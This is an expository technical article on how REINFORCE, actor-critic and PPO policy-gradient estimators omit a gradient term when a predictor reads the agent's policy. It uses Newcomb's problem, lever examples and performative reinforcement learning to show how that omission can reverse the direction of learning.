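# Score-function policy gradients when a predictor reads the policy: what REINFORCE and actor-critic methods leave out

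## Learning agents, predictors and Newcomb's problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. Policy-gradient methods are a family of algorithms that change the agent's rule of behaviour, called its policy, in small steps, each in the direction that seems to raise the average reward. REINFORCE is the simplest of them, and actor-critic methods build on it. They all calculate that direction on the assumption, usually unstated, that the policy affects the world only through the actions it produces. The assumption is false if something in the world can read the policy itself and respond to it. Newcomb's problem, a well-known example from philosophy, describes such a situation and is small enough to work out by hand.

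*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the usual setting. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment returns a reward (a number) and a new state. The agent aims for a high return, which is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, the setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). In an MDP, an action's effects therefore don't depend on how the agent came to choose it. In one of the textbook's examples, an agent on hard ground that tries to move to a patch of sand gets there with probability 0.8. That probability is the same whether the agent always tries to move or tries only once in a hundred visits.

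An agent's policy, π, gives each action a probability in each state, and the agent draws its action from those probabilities. The policy parameters, θ, are the adjustable numbers that determine the probabilities. In a large language model, θ is the network's billions of weights and an action is a piece of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how a second network, the reward model, supplies a single number as the reward for each prompt and completion. An agent with only two actions needs just one parameter. It can take the first action with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is one half at θ = 0 and approaches 1 as θ grows.

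Expected reward, J(θ), is the average return of an agent that runs with parameters θ. One can picture J as a landscape over the possible settings of θ, and learning as a walk uphill. The slope at the current position is the gradient ∇J(θ), which has one entry for each parameter, and the learner repeats the step

θ ← θ + α∇J(θ)

where α is a small positive step size. The learner has no map of this landscape, so it has to estimate the slope from the actions it takes and the rewards that follow.

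### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Before you choose, a reliable predictor has forecast your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would one-box, and left that box empty if it predicted that you would two-box. You know the whole setup except the forecast.

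Two respectable principles conflict here. Dominance favours taking both boxes, because that gets you $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whatever the opaque box holds. Expected utility, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities, favours taking only the opaque box if the predictor is accurate enough. If it is right 99 times in 100, whichever way people choose, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. With these payoffs, one-boxers average more whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 per cent.

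Causal decision theory ranks an act by what it would cause, and holds fixed whatever the act cannot influence. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so the theory recommends taking both boxes. Evidential decision theory ranks an act by how well things are likely to go given that one performs it, using ordinary conditional probabilities. One-boxing is strong evidence that the box is full, so the theory recommends taking only that box.

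The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* presents the main argument for one-boxing, that one-boxers end up richer, and the reply from causal decision theorists. They answer that the set-up is peculiar in rewarding irrational people, and that even a one-boxer who faces an infallible predictor gives up $1,000 they could have taken. A causal decision theorist can agree that someone who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to one-box, since the disposition prompts the favourable prediction, and still hold that one-boxing itself is a mistake at the moment of choice.

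For a learning agent that truce is more than a debating point. Training happens before the agent reaches the boxes, and what it shapes is the disposition. If the predictor reads the disposition, then training influences the contents of the box, even though no single choice does. (Which of the two theories such a learner follows is a dispute of its own.)

### A decision process that depends on the policy

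An MDP has no place to put a predictor of this sort, because its rewards and transitions depend on the action and never on the probabilities behind the action. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), added the missing slot. Their Newcomblike decision process consists of

- a finite set of states S and a finite set of actions A;
- a transition function T(s, a, π), which gives the next state, possibly at random;
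- a bounded reward function R(s, a, s′, π), also possibly random, where s′ is the next state;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1.

The process differs from an ordinary MDP only in that T and R can depend on π. Both functions are also defined for actions that the policy never takes, so we can ask what reward two-boxing would give an agent that is certain to one-box. A policy is optimal if it has the highest expected return when that same policy selects the actions and is the π in T and R.

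Performative reinforcement learning, a neighbouring field, studies much the same setting from a different starting point. In this field, as in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each deployed policy π produces its own MDP, with transitions P_π and rewards r_π. Bell and colleagues' term "Newcomblike" is also in current use, for example in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), which tests agents that plan for the worst case on small Newcomblike problems.

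In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem there is one state, the agent makes one choice, and the sums are smaller. The transparent box is worth 5 and a full opaque box 10. Write p for the probability that the policy one-boxes. The opaque box is full with probability p too, and once p is given, chance alone settles whether it is full, with no further link to the action that the agent happens to draw. The payoffs form a matrix M, with a row for each action and a column for each prediction:

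| M | Predicts one-boxing (box full) | Predicts two-boxing (box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | 10 | 0 |
| Two-box | 15 | 5 |

In either column the lower number is larger by 5, which is the dominance argument again. For the expected reward, one-boxing happens with probability p and then pays 10p on average, while two-boxing happens with probability 1 − p and then pays 15p + 5(1 − p), or 5 + 10p. So

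J = p · 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p.

This increases with p, from 5 at p = 0 to 10 at p = 1, so always one-boxing is optimal. Two-boxing still pays 5 more for any fixed contents of the box.

The two facts are consistent because the policy enters the sum twice. If π is the column of probabilities (p, 1 − p), then J = πᵀMπ, where the left-hand π weights the rows as the agent's choice and the right-hand π weights the columns as the prediction. If the box were full with a probability q that did not depend on p, expected reward would be 5 + 10q − 5p, which falls as p rises. Setting q equal to p gives 5 + 5p, which rises with p.

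For the one-parameter policy above, the slope of J is 5p(1 − p), which is positive everywhere. At θ = 0 the agent one-boxes half the time, J is 7.5 and the slope is 1.25. A step of size α = 0.4 moves θ to 0.5, which raises p to about 0.62 and J to about 8.1. A learner that actually followed the gradient of J would keep moving towards certain one-boxing. Bell and colleagues named policy-gradient methods among the extensions they left open. Their theorems concern value-based learners, which estimate how much each action is worth and favour the action with the highest estimate.

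Setting the chance of a full box equal to p is a modelling choice, and other choices give different problems. Suppose instead that the predictor knows p exactly and fills the box whenever p is above one half. An agent with p just over one half then always finds the box full and still two-boxes nearly half the time. It averages just under 12.5, compared with 10 for an agent that always one-boxes. Moving p closer to one half, while keeping it above one half, always raises the average slightly, so no policy is optimal. Versions of Newcomb's problem often rule this out by stipulating that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to randomise, but then the chance of a full box jumps from 0 to 1 at p = 1. Bell and colleagues mostly consider processes in which rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, which guarantees that an optimal policy exists. An MDP always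 has a deterministic optimal policy, but in some Newcomblike processes every optimal policy randomises.

Their motivating case is about autonomous cars. Suppose a company tests one by letting it decide at random each morning whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers can't tell which sort of day it is, so they treat the car the same on both. The car has fewer accidents on careful days and its journeys take only a little longer, so the test favours careful driving. The company then puts a fleet of careful cars on the road. People learn that these cars rarely take risks, and may start to cut in on them and deny them right of way. Journeys get longer, and some of the safety gain disappears. Careful driving is like two-boxing in Newcomb's problem because it is better for any fixed attitude of the other drivers, but adopting it as a policy makes that attitude worse.

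Some evidence suggests that drivers do respond like this. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, compared 706 cases of a human driver cutting in ahead of a Waymo car with 3,172 cases of one cutting in ahead of another human driver. The median gap was 7.58 metres for the Waymo cars and 9.57 metres for the human-driven ones, and a similar difference remained after they matched the cases for speed. Gaps under 5 metres were rarer in front of the Waymo cars, though. Drivers may be exploiting a car that they know will yield, or they may have learned that it brakes smoothly and feel safer close to it. In either case they react to how the car generally behaves, as the Newcomblike model requires. But the study didn't compare two Waymo driving policies, so it can't show how much the gaps would change if Waymo's cars became more assertive.

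One could also model the fleet as a game in which the company moves first and the drivers choose their best response. Bell and colleagues doubt that real drivers do this, because most people reason poorly about rare events such as crashes and work from a simplified picture of the car's policy. A Newcomblike decision process lets the environment respond in any way, sensible or not. Bell and colleagues also think that most real cases are only partly Newcomblike, since most of what surrounds a car depends on what it does and not on its policy.

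### What the predictor reads

So far we have assumed that the predictor knows p, without explaining how. We use "predictor" broadly, to mean any part of the environment whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy, action or random seed as well as on the state. It might read any of four things.

- **The parameters.** The predictor has θ, works out p, and fills the box with probability p.
- **Its own sample from the policy.** The predictor runs a copy of the agent with fresh randomness, and fills the box if the copy one-boxes. Exact probabilities can be hard to extract from source code, as Bell and colleagues point out, but anyone who can run the code can estimate them this way.
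- **The action actually sampled.** The forecast tracks the very action that the agent takes. Most versions of Newcomb's problem are like this, with some fixed accuracy, and an ordinary MDP can represent them, because the reward then depends on the action alone.
- **The random seed.** A computer's "random" draws normally come from a deterministic generator that starts from a number, the seed. A predictor with both θ and the seed can compute the agent's action before the agent takes it.

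If the predictor makes no errors, J = 5 + 5p in all four cases, but the agent's experience differs. Take an agent with p = 1/2. Against a predictor that reads the parameters or draws its own sample, the box is full half the time whatever the agent does, so one-boxing yields 5 on average and two-boxing yields 10. Against a predictor that knows the actual action, one-boxing always yields 10 and two-boxing always yields 5. Expected reward is 7.5 either way, but a learner that judges actions by the rewards that follow them will conclude that two-boxing is better in the first case and that one-boxing is better in the second.

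The timing of a coin flip can determine which of the two situations an agent is in. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* allows an agent to draw a whole policy at random at the start of each episode, and assumes that the environment responds to the drawn policy rather than to the probabilities used to draw it. Suppose the agent flips a coin at the start to choose between "always one-box" and "always two-box", and the predictor reads the result. The forecast is then always right, and one-boxing earns more. If the agent instead keeps a single policy with p = 1/2 and flips the coin in front of the boxes, the forecast is right half the time, and two-boxing earns more.

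## How the score-function estimator is derived, and the assumption it makes

The score-function estimator estimates the slope of J from sampled actions and rewards, without the payoff matrix that the hand calculation used. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) traces it to several groups in the 1960s, one of which was working on nuclear reactor design. Operations researchers later applied it to simulated queues and called it the likelihood-ratio method. Williams derived it for neural networks in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (1992) and named the resulting family of algorithms REINFORCE.

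### One decision

Suppose the agent makes a single choice and then receives a reward. Write π_θ(a) for the probability of action a, and R(a) for the average reward that follows it. Expected reward is

J(θ) = Σ_a π_θ(a) R(a)

Now differentiate with respect to θ. If R(a) is a fixed number for each action, only the probabilities change:

∇J(θ) = Σ_a R(a) ∇π_θ(a)

The agent can't estimate this sum simply by acting, because the weights ∇π_θ(a) aren't probabilities. They add up to zero, so some of them are usually negative. A rule of calculus gets round this. The derivative of log x is 1/x, so ∇log π_θ(a) equals ∇π_θ(a) divided by π_θ(a), and therefore

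∇π_θ(a) = π_θ(a) ∇log π_θ(a)

This is the log-derivative identity. Substituting it into the sum gives

∇J(θ) = Σ_a π_θ(a) R(a) ∇log π_θ(a) = E[R(a) ∇log π_θ(a)]

where E is the average over actions drawn from the policy. The factor ∇log π_θ(a) is the action's score, and it gives the direction in which to move θ to make that action more likely. The agent draws an action, multiplies the reward by the score, and averages over as many draws as it can afford. It can compute the score from its own network. Even a single draw gives an unbiased estimate, which means one that is right on average, though it may be a long way off on any given occasion.

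The derivation makes its assumption in the first differentiation, which treats R(a) as constant in θ. Williams states the assumption in his proof, writing that once the output of a unit in the network is given, the unit's weight has "no influence on the ultimate value of r", where r is the reward. In their survey, Mohamed and colleagues build the assumption into their notation by averaging a function f(x; φ) whose parameters φ are separate from the θ that controls how x is drawn. The function can be a black box, such as a physics simulator or a graphics engine, but θ must not be one of its inputs.

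Williams also assumes that the environment is stationary, meaning that the probability of each reward for a given input and output doesn't change between trials. He needs this for expected reward to be a function of the weights alone. Stationarity alone needn't exclude a predictor. In the Newcomb model, J = 5 + 5p is a well-defined function of θ, and the reward probabilities don't change while θ is fixed. The derivation fails there because it assumes that the weights don't affect the reward once the output is fixed.

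The derivation has a second, more technical condition, because it swaps a derivative with a sum. With finitely many actions, the swap is always allowed. With continuous actions, it needs some smoothness, which machine-learning models usually have. Mohamed and colleagues give an example where the condition fails, in which x is uniform between 0 and θ and the reward is x. The mean is θ/2, so the true slope is 1/2. The density is 1/θ, so the score is −1/θ and the average of reward times score is −1/2. The estimate has the right size but the wrong sign, because the score accounts for the falling density but not for the moving upper limit. Predictors raise a different problem, but this example shows that a broken assumption can reverse the direction of learning without producing an error message.

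### Two levers at even odds

Take an ordinary choice with no predictor. Lever A always pays 6 and lever B always pays 2. The agent pulls A with probability p, set by the same one-parameter policy as before, and the slope of p is p(1 − p). Dividing that slope by p gives A's score, 1 − p. The probability of B falls at the same rate, so B's score is −p(1 − p)/(1 − p), or −p. At p = 0.5 the numbers are:

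| Lever | Probability | Reward | Score | Reward × score | (Reward − 4) × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| Average | | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The estimator's average is 1, which matches the slope of J with respect to θ. Since J = 6p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 4p, that slope is 4p(1 − p), which equals 1 at p = 0.5.

No single draw of reward times score equals 1, though; a pull of A gives 3 and a pull of B gives −1. After a pull of B, the learner lowers θ and makes the worse lever more likely, because the estimator reinforces any action that earns a positive reward. The learner still improves on average, since A's reward is higher and produces a larger update.

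The average score is zero in general, not only in the table. When one of two quantities averages zero, the average of their product is their covariance, so the slope of J is the covariance between reward and score, as Mohamed and colleagues note. Williams likewise describes REINFORCE as measuring a correlation between variations in behaviour and variations in reward. At p = 0.5, the high rewards come with pulls of A, and the estimator uses only this association. Every draw in the batch comes from the same θ, so the covariance can't capture how a different θ would have changed the payoffs themselves.

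### A whole trajectory

Most tasks involve many decisions. A trajectory τ records one run of the agent: the first state s_0, the action a_0, the reward and state that follow, the next action, and so on for T steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes its probability as a product, with the rewards on the environment's side:

P_θ(τ) = ρ(s_0) × Π_t π_θ(a_t | s_t) P(s_{t+1}, r_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

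Here ρ gives the probability of each starting state, and Π_t multiplies over the T steps. Each step contributes one factor from the policy and one from the environment. If G(τ) is the return of the trajectory, then J is the sum of P_θ(τ) G(τ) over all trajectories. The argument for one decision carries over with trajectories in place of actions, and gives

∇J(θ) = E[G(τ) ∇log P_θ(τ)]

This doesn't look like progress, because the agent doesn't know P_θ(τ). The environment's factors are in it. But a logarithm turns the product into a sum:

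log P_θ(τ) = log ρ(s_0) + Σ_t log π_θ(a_t | s_t) + Σ_t log P(s_{t+1}, r_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

The policy terms depend on θ. The derivation assumes that the others don't:

∇log ρ(s_0) = 0 and ∇log P(s_{t+1}, r_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) = 0

This is the premise of parameter-free dynamics, and everything that goes wrong with a predictor goes wrong at this line. If one grants it, the environment drops out, leaving the many-step form of REINFORCE:

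∇J(θ) = E[G(τ) Σ_t ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t)]

Suppose the agent tries to move from hard ground to sand with probability p, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8. The probability that it tries and arrives is 0.8p, whose logarithm is log 0.8 + log p. Differentiating with respect to the logit of p removes log 0.8 and leaves 1 − p, so the agent can compute the score without knowing the success probability.

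Textbooks usually state the premise in only a few words. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* puts it in a subordinate clause. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), which derives GRPO, a current method for training language models, from the same equation, puts a brace marked "= 0" under each of the environment's terms. The derivation in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also sets both terms to zero. For a model that only writes text, the premise is trivially true of transitions, because the next state is the old text with one more token (a word or part of a word) added. It is true of rewards as long as the reward model stays the same while θ changes.

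The premise allows θ to have any amount of influence on which states the agent visits and which rewards it collects, provided the influence passes through the actions. Suppose another driver watches the car for ten minutes and then decides whether to cut in. If those ten minutes are part of the trajectory, the driver's decision depends on past states and actions, and the estimator credits the car's early behaviour for its effect on what happens later. The premise excludes direct dependence on θ, where the same states and actions would have led to something else if the policy had given those actions different probabilities. A driver who has read the car's software, or who knows its reputation from other journeys, may respond to those probabilities directly.

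Earlier work on simulation didn't need this premise. Glynn (1987), in *Likelihood Ratio Gradient Estimation*, considers a system with random steps, such as a queue whose service rate is θ, and wants the derivative of its expected running cost. He lets θ appear in the starting distribution, the transition probabilities and the cost function, and his formula includes a derivative for each. This is possible because anyone simulating a queue has written down its transition probabilities and can differentiate them. In the leading example of Glynn (1990), *Likelihood Ratio Gradient Estimation for Stochastic Systems*, θ is close to a policy in the modern sense. It is the fraction of a computer's jobs that go to the first of two devices, and the designer wants jobs to finish quickly. Reinforcement learning researchers applied the same mathematics to environments whose transition probabilities nobody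 had written down. They couldn't compute the terms for the environment, and setting those terms to zero made the method usable.

### The policy gradient theorem

A return for the whole trajectory reinforces every action in it by the same amount, including actions that came after the reward. Williams found the episodic version of REINFORCE especially slow for this reason. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, rewrote the gradient in terms of what each action leads to.

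Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterwards. Let V(s) be the expected return from s when the policy picks the first action too. The two are linked:

V(s) = Σ_a π_θ(a | s) Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The proof differentiates both. In the first equation π_θ and Q can each change with θ, so the product rule gives two terms:

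∇V(s) = Σ_a [Q(s, a) ∇π_θ(a | s) + π_θ(a | s) ∇Q(s, a)]

In the second, Sutton and colleagues differentiate only V(s′):

∇Q(s, a) = γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) ∇V(s′)

The reward R(s, a) has vanished, and the transition probabilities remain only as fixed weights. This is the premise of parameter-free dynamics again, with a recursion in place of a product. From here the proof unrolls. The gradient of V at one state depends on its gradient at the next states, which depends on the states after those, and each further step brings another factor of γ. For a fixed starting state, collecting the terms gives the policy gradient theorem:

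∇J(θ) = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a Q(s, a) ∇π_θ(a | s)

The weight d(s) adds up the chances of being in state s at each time t, discounted by γ to the power t.

Sutton and colleagues point out that the formula has no derivative of d(s). If the premise holds, the formula still accounts for the policy's effect on which states the agent visits, because Q(s, a) includes the value of the states that an action leads to. It leaves out only a direct effect of θ on rewards or transitions. Basu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, start from the same theorem and allow such an effect, which adds one term for rewards and one for transitions.

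Sutton and colleagues also used the theorem to prove that, in any MDP with bounded rewards, a learner of this kind converges to a point where the gradient of J is zero, given suitable step sizes and a suitable approximation of Q. A Newcomblike decision process isn't an MDP, so their proof doesn't cover it.

### Baselines, advantages and critics

Estimates from REINFORCE vary a great deal from one draw to the next, and practitioners nearly always subtract something from the reward before multiplying by the score. The number they subtract is called a baseline. Any constant b is allowed, because the score averages zero:

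E[b ∇log π_θ(a)] = b Σ_a π_θ(a) ∇log π_θ(a) = b Σ_a ∇π_θ(a) = b ∇1 = 0

The third step uses the fact that the probabilities add up to 1 for every θ. A baseline therefore changes individual estimates but not their average.

The last column of the lever table uses a baseline of 4, the average reward. The pull of A counts as 2 better than average and the pull of B as 2 worse. Both draws give an estimate of exactly 1, so the estimate has no noise. The noise disappears completely here because the odds are even and the two payoffs are fixed, but some of the benefit is general. Williams observed that when every reward is positive and the baseline is zero, a two-action learner performs a biased random walk and can settle on the worse action. With any baseline between the two payoffs, every step favours the better action.

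The full REINFORCE rule changes each weight by α(r − b) times the score, where α is the step size, r is the reward and b is the baseline. The name is an acronym for this formula, "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". Williams proved that the average change is α times the gradient of expected reward if α is the same for every weight. The baseline may be a running average of past rewards and may depend on the state, but it must not depend on the action just drawn.

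The natural baseline for a state is V(s). What remains after subtracting it is the advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

or how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. Since the agent knows neither Q nor V, an actor-critic method trains a second function, the critic, to estimate one of them from experience. The policy is the actor. A simple estimate of the advantage is the critic's surprise after one step:

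δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) add up these surprises over later steps, multiplying each by another factor of γλ for every step ahead, where λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the critic's intermediate estimates cancel, leaving the rewards received, the critic's value for the last state, and the baseline V(s).

Sutton and colleagues showed that a critic's errors cancel in the policy gradient if the derivative of the critic with respect to its own weights equals the actor's score and the critic has converged to a least-squares fit to Q. Such a critic averages zero over the policy's actions in each state, so in effect it estimates the advantage.

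None of this changes the premise. A critic trained under the current policy learns values that include the environment's response to that policy, so they can be accurate even when a predictor is at work. But the actor's update treats those values as constants. Suppose that raising θ would raise V(s) because the environment would respond more favorably. The critic will reflect that increase only after θ has risen and more rewards have come in. The update subtracts the same V(s) from the return of every action and never differentiates V(s) with respect to θ.

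### Ratio objectives and PPO

Plain REINFORCE uses each batch of experience for one step. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method that Schulman and colleagues introduced, takes several steps on the same batch. It does so by comparing the new policy with the one that collected the data, whose parameters are θ_old. For each action in the batch it forms the ratio of the new probability to the old:

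ratio(θ) = π_θ(a | s) / π_θ_old(a | s)

The simplest objective is the average of ratio(θ) × A(s, a) over the batch. At θ = θ_old the ratio is 1 and its gradient is the score, so the first step is in the same direction as an ordinary policy gradient step.

With the levers one can see what the ratio does. The agent collects its data at p = 0.5 and considers moving to p = 0.6. The ratio is 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B. With raw rewards in place of advantages, the average over old data is

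0.5 × 1.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 2 = 4.4

which is exactly J at p = 0.6, since 2 + 4 × 0.6 = 4.4. For a single decision with fixed payoffs the agreement is exact at every p, and the agent can work out how a policy would do without trying it. The calculation reuses the payoffs 6 and 2, however. Had the levers paid differently for an agent with p = 0.6, the answer would have been wrong, and the old data could not have shown it.

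For trajectories of more than one step, the ratio of the probabilities under two policies contains the environment's probabilities in both the numerator and the denominator. If these are the same for both policies, as the score-function derivation also assumes, they cancel and leave only ratios of action probabilities. PPO uses the ratio for one action at a time and doesn't correct for the change in how often each state is visited, so over many steps its objective is only an approximation, even in an ordinary MDP.

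PPO is best known for clipping, which stops the objective from increasing once a ratio has moved past 1 − ε or 1 + ε in the direction that would raise it. Schulman and colleagues suggest ε = 0.2. In the lever example, with a baseline of 4, both ratios reach their limits at p = 0.6, so moving p further doesn't improve the objective on that batch. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping or any other penalty. Clipping therefore makes repeated steps much safer, but *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that it limits the incentive to move, not the movement itself. It also doesn't change the direction of the first step, so a learner that starts in the wrong direction will still go that way under PPO, but in smaller steps.

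### Learning without a model

This premise lets the estimator work without a model of the environment. Knowing how a robot's leg slips on gravel, or how a person will answer a message, is often harder than learning to act well, and a method that needs the derivatives of those responses would be useless in most places where people want to apply it. *Policy Gradient with Second Order Momentum* (2025) states in a lemma that the score involves only the policy's own log-probabilities, so a learner can estimate it from experience without knowing the environment's dynamics. Williams thought "non-model-based" might be a better description of his algorithms than "simple".

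The main alternative, the pathwise gradient, follows the effect of θ through the sampled action and into the reward, so it needs a differentiable reward function. That rules out most black-box rewards. It also rules out discrete choices, such as between two boxes or two levers, because the action doesn't change smoothly with θ. The score-function estimator handles both discrete and continuous choices. Its usual drawback is noise, as *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) notes, and most research on improving it has tried to reduce that noise.

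Unlike noise, a false premise may not be visible in the data. Suppose a predictor reads θ and nothing else about the agent. While θ stays fixed, the predictor's way of responding does too, and the agent's record of states, actions and rewards looks exactly like a record from some ordinary MDP. No amount of data from one policy can reveal the difference. To detect it, one would have to compare policies and find that the same action in the same state had a different average reward under the old θ than under the new. REINFORCE doesn't make this comparison or keep the data needed to make it.

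## The term that goes missing when the predictor reads the parameters

The log-derivative identity holds for any probability that depends on θ, including the probability with which a predictor fills a box. So we can redo the derivation for a single decision without assuming that θ acts only through the action. Let o be an outcome that chance settles, such as a full or an empty box, and let P_θ(o | a) be its probability given the action a. The subscript on P is new. It allows the same action to have different consequences for agents with different parameters. If the reward is R(a, o), then

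J(θ) = Σ_a Σ_o π_θ(a) P_θ(o | a) R(a, o)

Both probabilities now change with θ. The product rule gives one sum for each, and the identity turns each sum into an average:

∇J(θ) = E[R(a, o) ∇log π_θ(a)] + E[R(a, o) ∇log P_θ(o | a)]

REINFORCE estimates the average of reward times the score of the action under π_θ. The missing term has the same form but uses the score of the outcome under P_θ. The agent can compute the action's score from its own network, but to compute the outcome's score, it would have to know how the predictor turns θ into a forecast.

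*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) gives a general rule that covers this case. The rule represents the calculation as a graph, with an arrow from each quantity to whatever depends directly on it. The gradient has a score term for each random quantity that θ reaches without passing through another random quantity, and an ordinary derivative for each reward that θ reaches in the same way. In an MDP, every path from θ to the environment passes through an action, so the gradient can be estimated without knowing the environment's probabilities. A predictor that reads θ adds an arrow that bypasses the action.

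### The sign reversal in Newcomb's problem

In the Newcomb model, the box is full with probability p whichever action the agent draws. With p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), a full box has the score 1 − p and an empty box has the score −p, the same as one-boxing and two-boxing. At p = 0.5 there are four equally likely cases:

| Action | Box | Reward | Reward × action's score | Reward × box's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
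| One-box | Full | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| One-box | Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-box | Full | 15 | −7.5 | 7.5 |
| Two-box | Empty | 5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Average | | 7.5 | −1.25 | 2.5 |

The two averages add up to 1.25, which is the slope of J at θ = 0. REINFORCE computes only the −1.25 term. With a step size of 0.4, the full gradient would move θ to 0.5, but REINFORCE moves it to −0.5 on average. The probability of one-boxing then falls to about 0.38, and expected reward falls from 7.5 to about 6.9.

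The same reversal happens at every p strictly between 0 and 1. Two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing whatever the box contains, so if the contents are held fixed, the expected payoff falls by 5 per unit of p. But raising p also raises the chance of a full box by the same amount, and a full box is worth 10 more than an empty one whatever the agent does.

| | Per unit of p | Per unit of θ |
|---|---|---|
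| Score-function estimator, on average | −5 | −5p(1 − p) |
| Missing term | +10 | +10p(1 − p) |
| Full gradient | +5 | +5p(1 − p) |

For a network with many parameters, the vector ∇p replaces p(1 − p). The estimator then averages −5∇p, while the full gradient is 5∇p, so the learner moves on average in the direction that decreases J fastest. The two vectors have equal length only because of the payoffs used here. With the original sums of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the estimator averages −1,000∇p and the full gradient is 999,000∇p.

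### Two copies of the parameters

The two effects are easier to keep apart if the parameters have two names. Let J(θ, φ) be the expected reward of an agent that acts with parameters θ while the predictor reads φ. The predictor actually reads the agent's own parameters, so J(θ) is J(θ, φ) at φ = θ. By the chain rule,

∇J(θ) = ∇₁J(θ, φ) + ∇₂J(θ, φ), with both evaluated at φ = θ

where ∇₁ varies θ alone and ∇₂ varies φ alone. The score-function estimator averages ∇₁J, the partial gradient, and the missing term is ∇₂J.

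For Newcomb's problem, let q be the probability of one-boxing under φ. Then J is again 5 + 10q − 5p, with partial derivatives −5 in p and +10 in q. When the learner moves p from 0.5 to 0.6, q also moves from 0.5 to 0.6, and J rises from 7.5 to 8. The estimator measures the effect of moving p to 0.6 while q stays at 0.5, which would lower J to 7.

PPO's ratio objective makes this substitution over a whole step. For a single decision, with raw rewards in place of advantages, it equals J(θ, θ_old). In data from p = 0.5, one-boxing averages 5 and two-boxing averages 10. To evaluate p = 0.6, the objective weights them by ratios of 1.2 and 0.8:

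0.5 × 1.2 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 7

The true value is 8. For p = 0.4, the objective gives 8 but the true value is 7, so the objective ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, use the same split for supervised learning, where a model's predictions can change the data. For example, if a bank judges applicants by their number of open credit lines, people may open more of them. Repeatedly retraining by gradient descent on fresh data follows only ∇₁. In their worked example, the loss is θz, and the data z have a mean that depends linearly on θ. If that mean is 2θ + 1, the expected loss is 2θ² + θ, which is lowest at θ = −0.25. But ∇₁ treats the data as given, so it equals 2θ + 1 and reaches zero only at θ = −0.5, twice as far from zero. The expected loss there is 0, the same as at θ = 0. In this example ∇₁ has the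 wrong sign only between −0.5 and −0.25, so a missing term can also let a learner move in the right direction at first and then overshoot.

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) likewise defines the value of one policy in the environment that another policy brings about. A policy is performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment it brings about, with that environment held fixed. It is performatively optimal if it has the highest expected reward once the environment's response to it is counted. Chen and Huang note that stability is neither necessary nor sufficient for optimality, and Newcomb's problem illustrates both points. Always two-boxing is stable but earns only 5, while always one-boxing is optimal but not stable, because an agent would earn more by taking both boxes if the box were certain to be full.

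### What the payoff matrix reveals

The split has a compact form when the forecast has the same probabilities as the policy itself, so that J = πᵀMπ for a payoff matrix M. If the policy changes by a small amount dπ, then

dJ = dπᵀMπ + πᵀM dπ = dπᵀ(Mπ + Mᵀπ)

The vector Mπ contains the average reward for each action under the current forecast probabilities. The estimator follows this vector and shifts probability towards actions with high entries. The vector Mᵀπ contains the average reward that the current policy would earn under each forecast, and this is the part that the estimator omits. For Newcomb's problem,

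Mπ = (10p, 5 + 10p)

Mᵀπ = (15 − 5p, 5 − 5p)

Moving probability from two-boxing to one-boxing changes J by the difference between the entries, which is −5 for Mπ and +10 for Mᵀπ.

If M is symmetric, Mᵀπ equals Mπ, so the full gradient is exactly twice the estimator's average. The learner then still moves in the right direction but at half the speed, which doubling the step size corrects.

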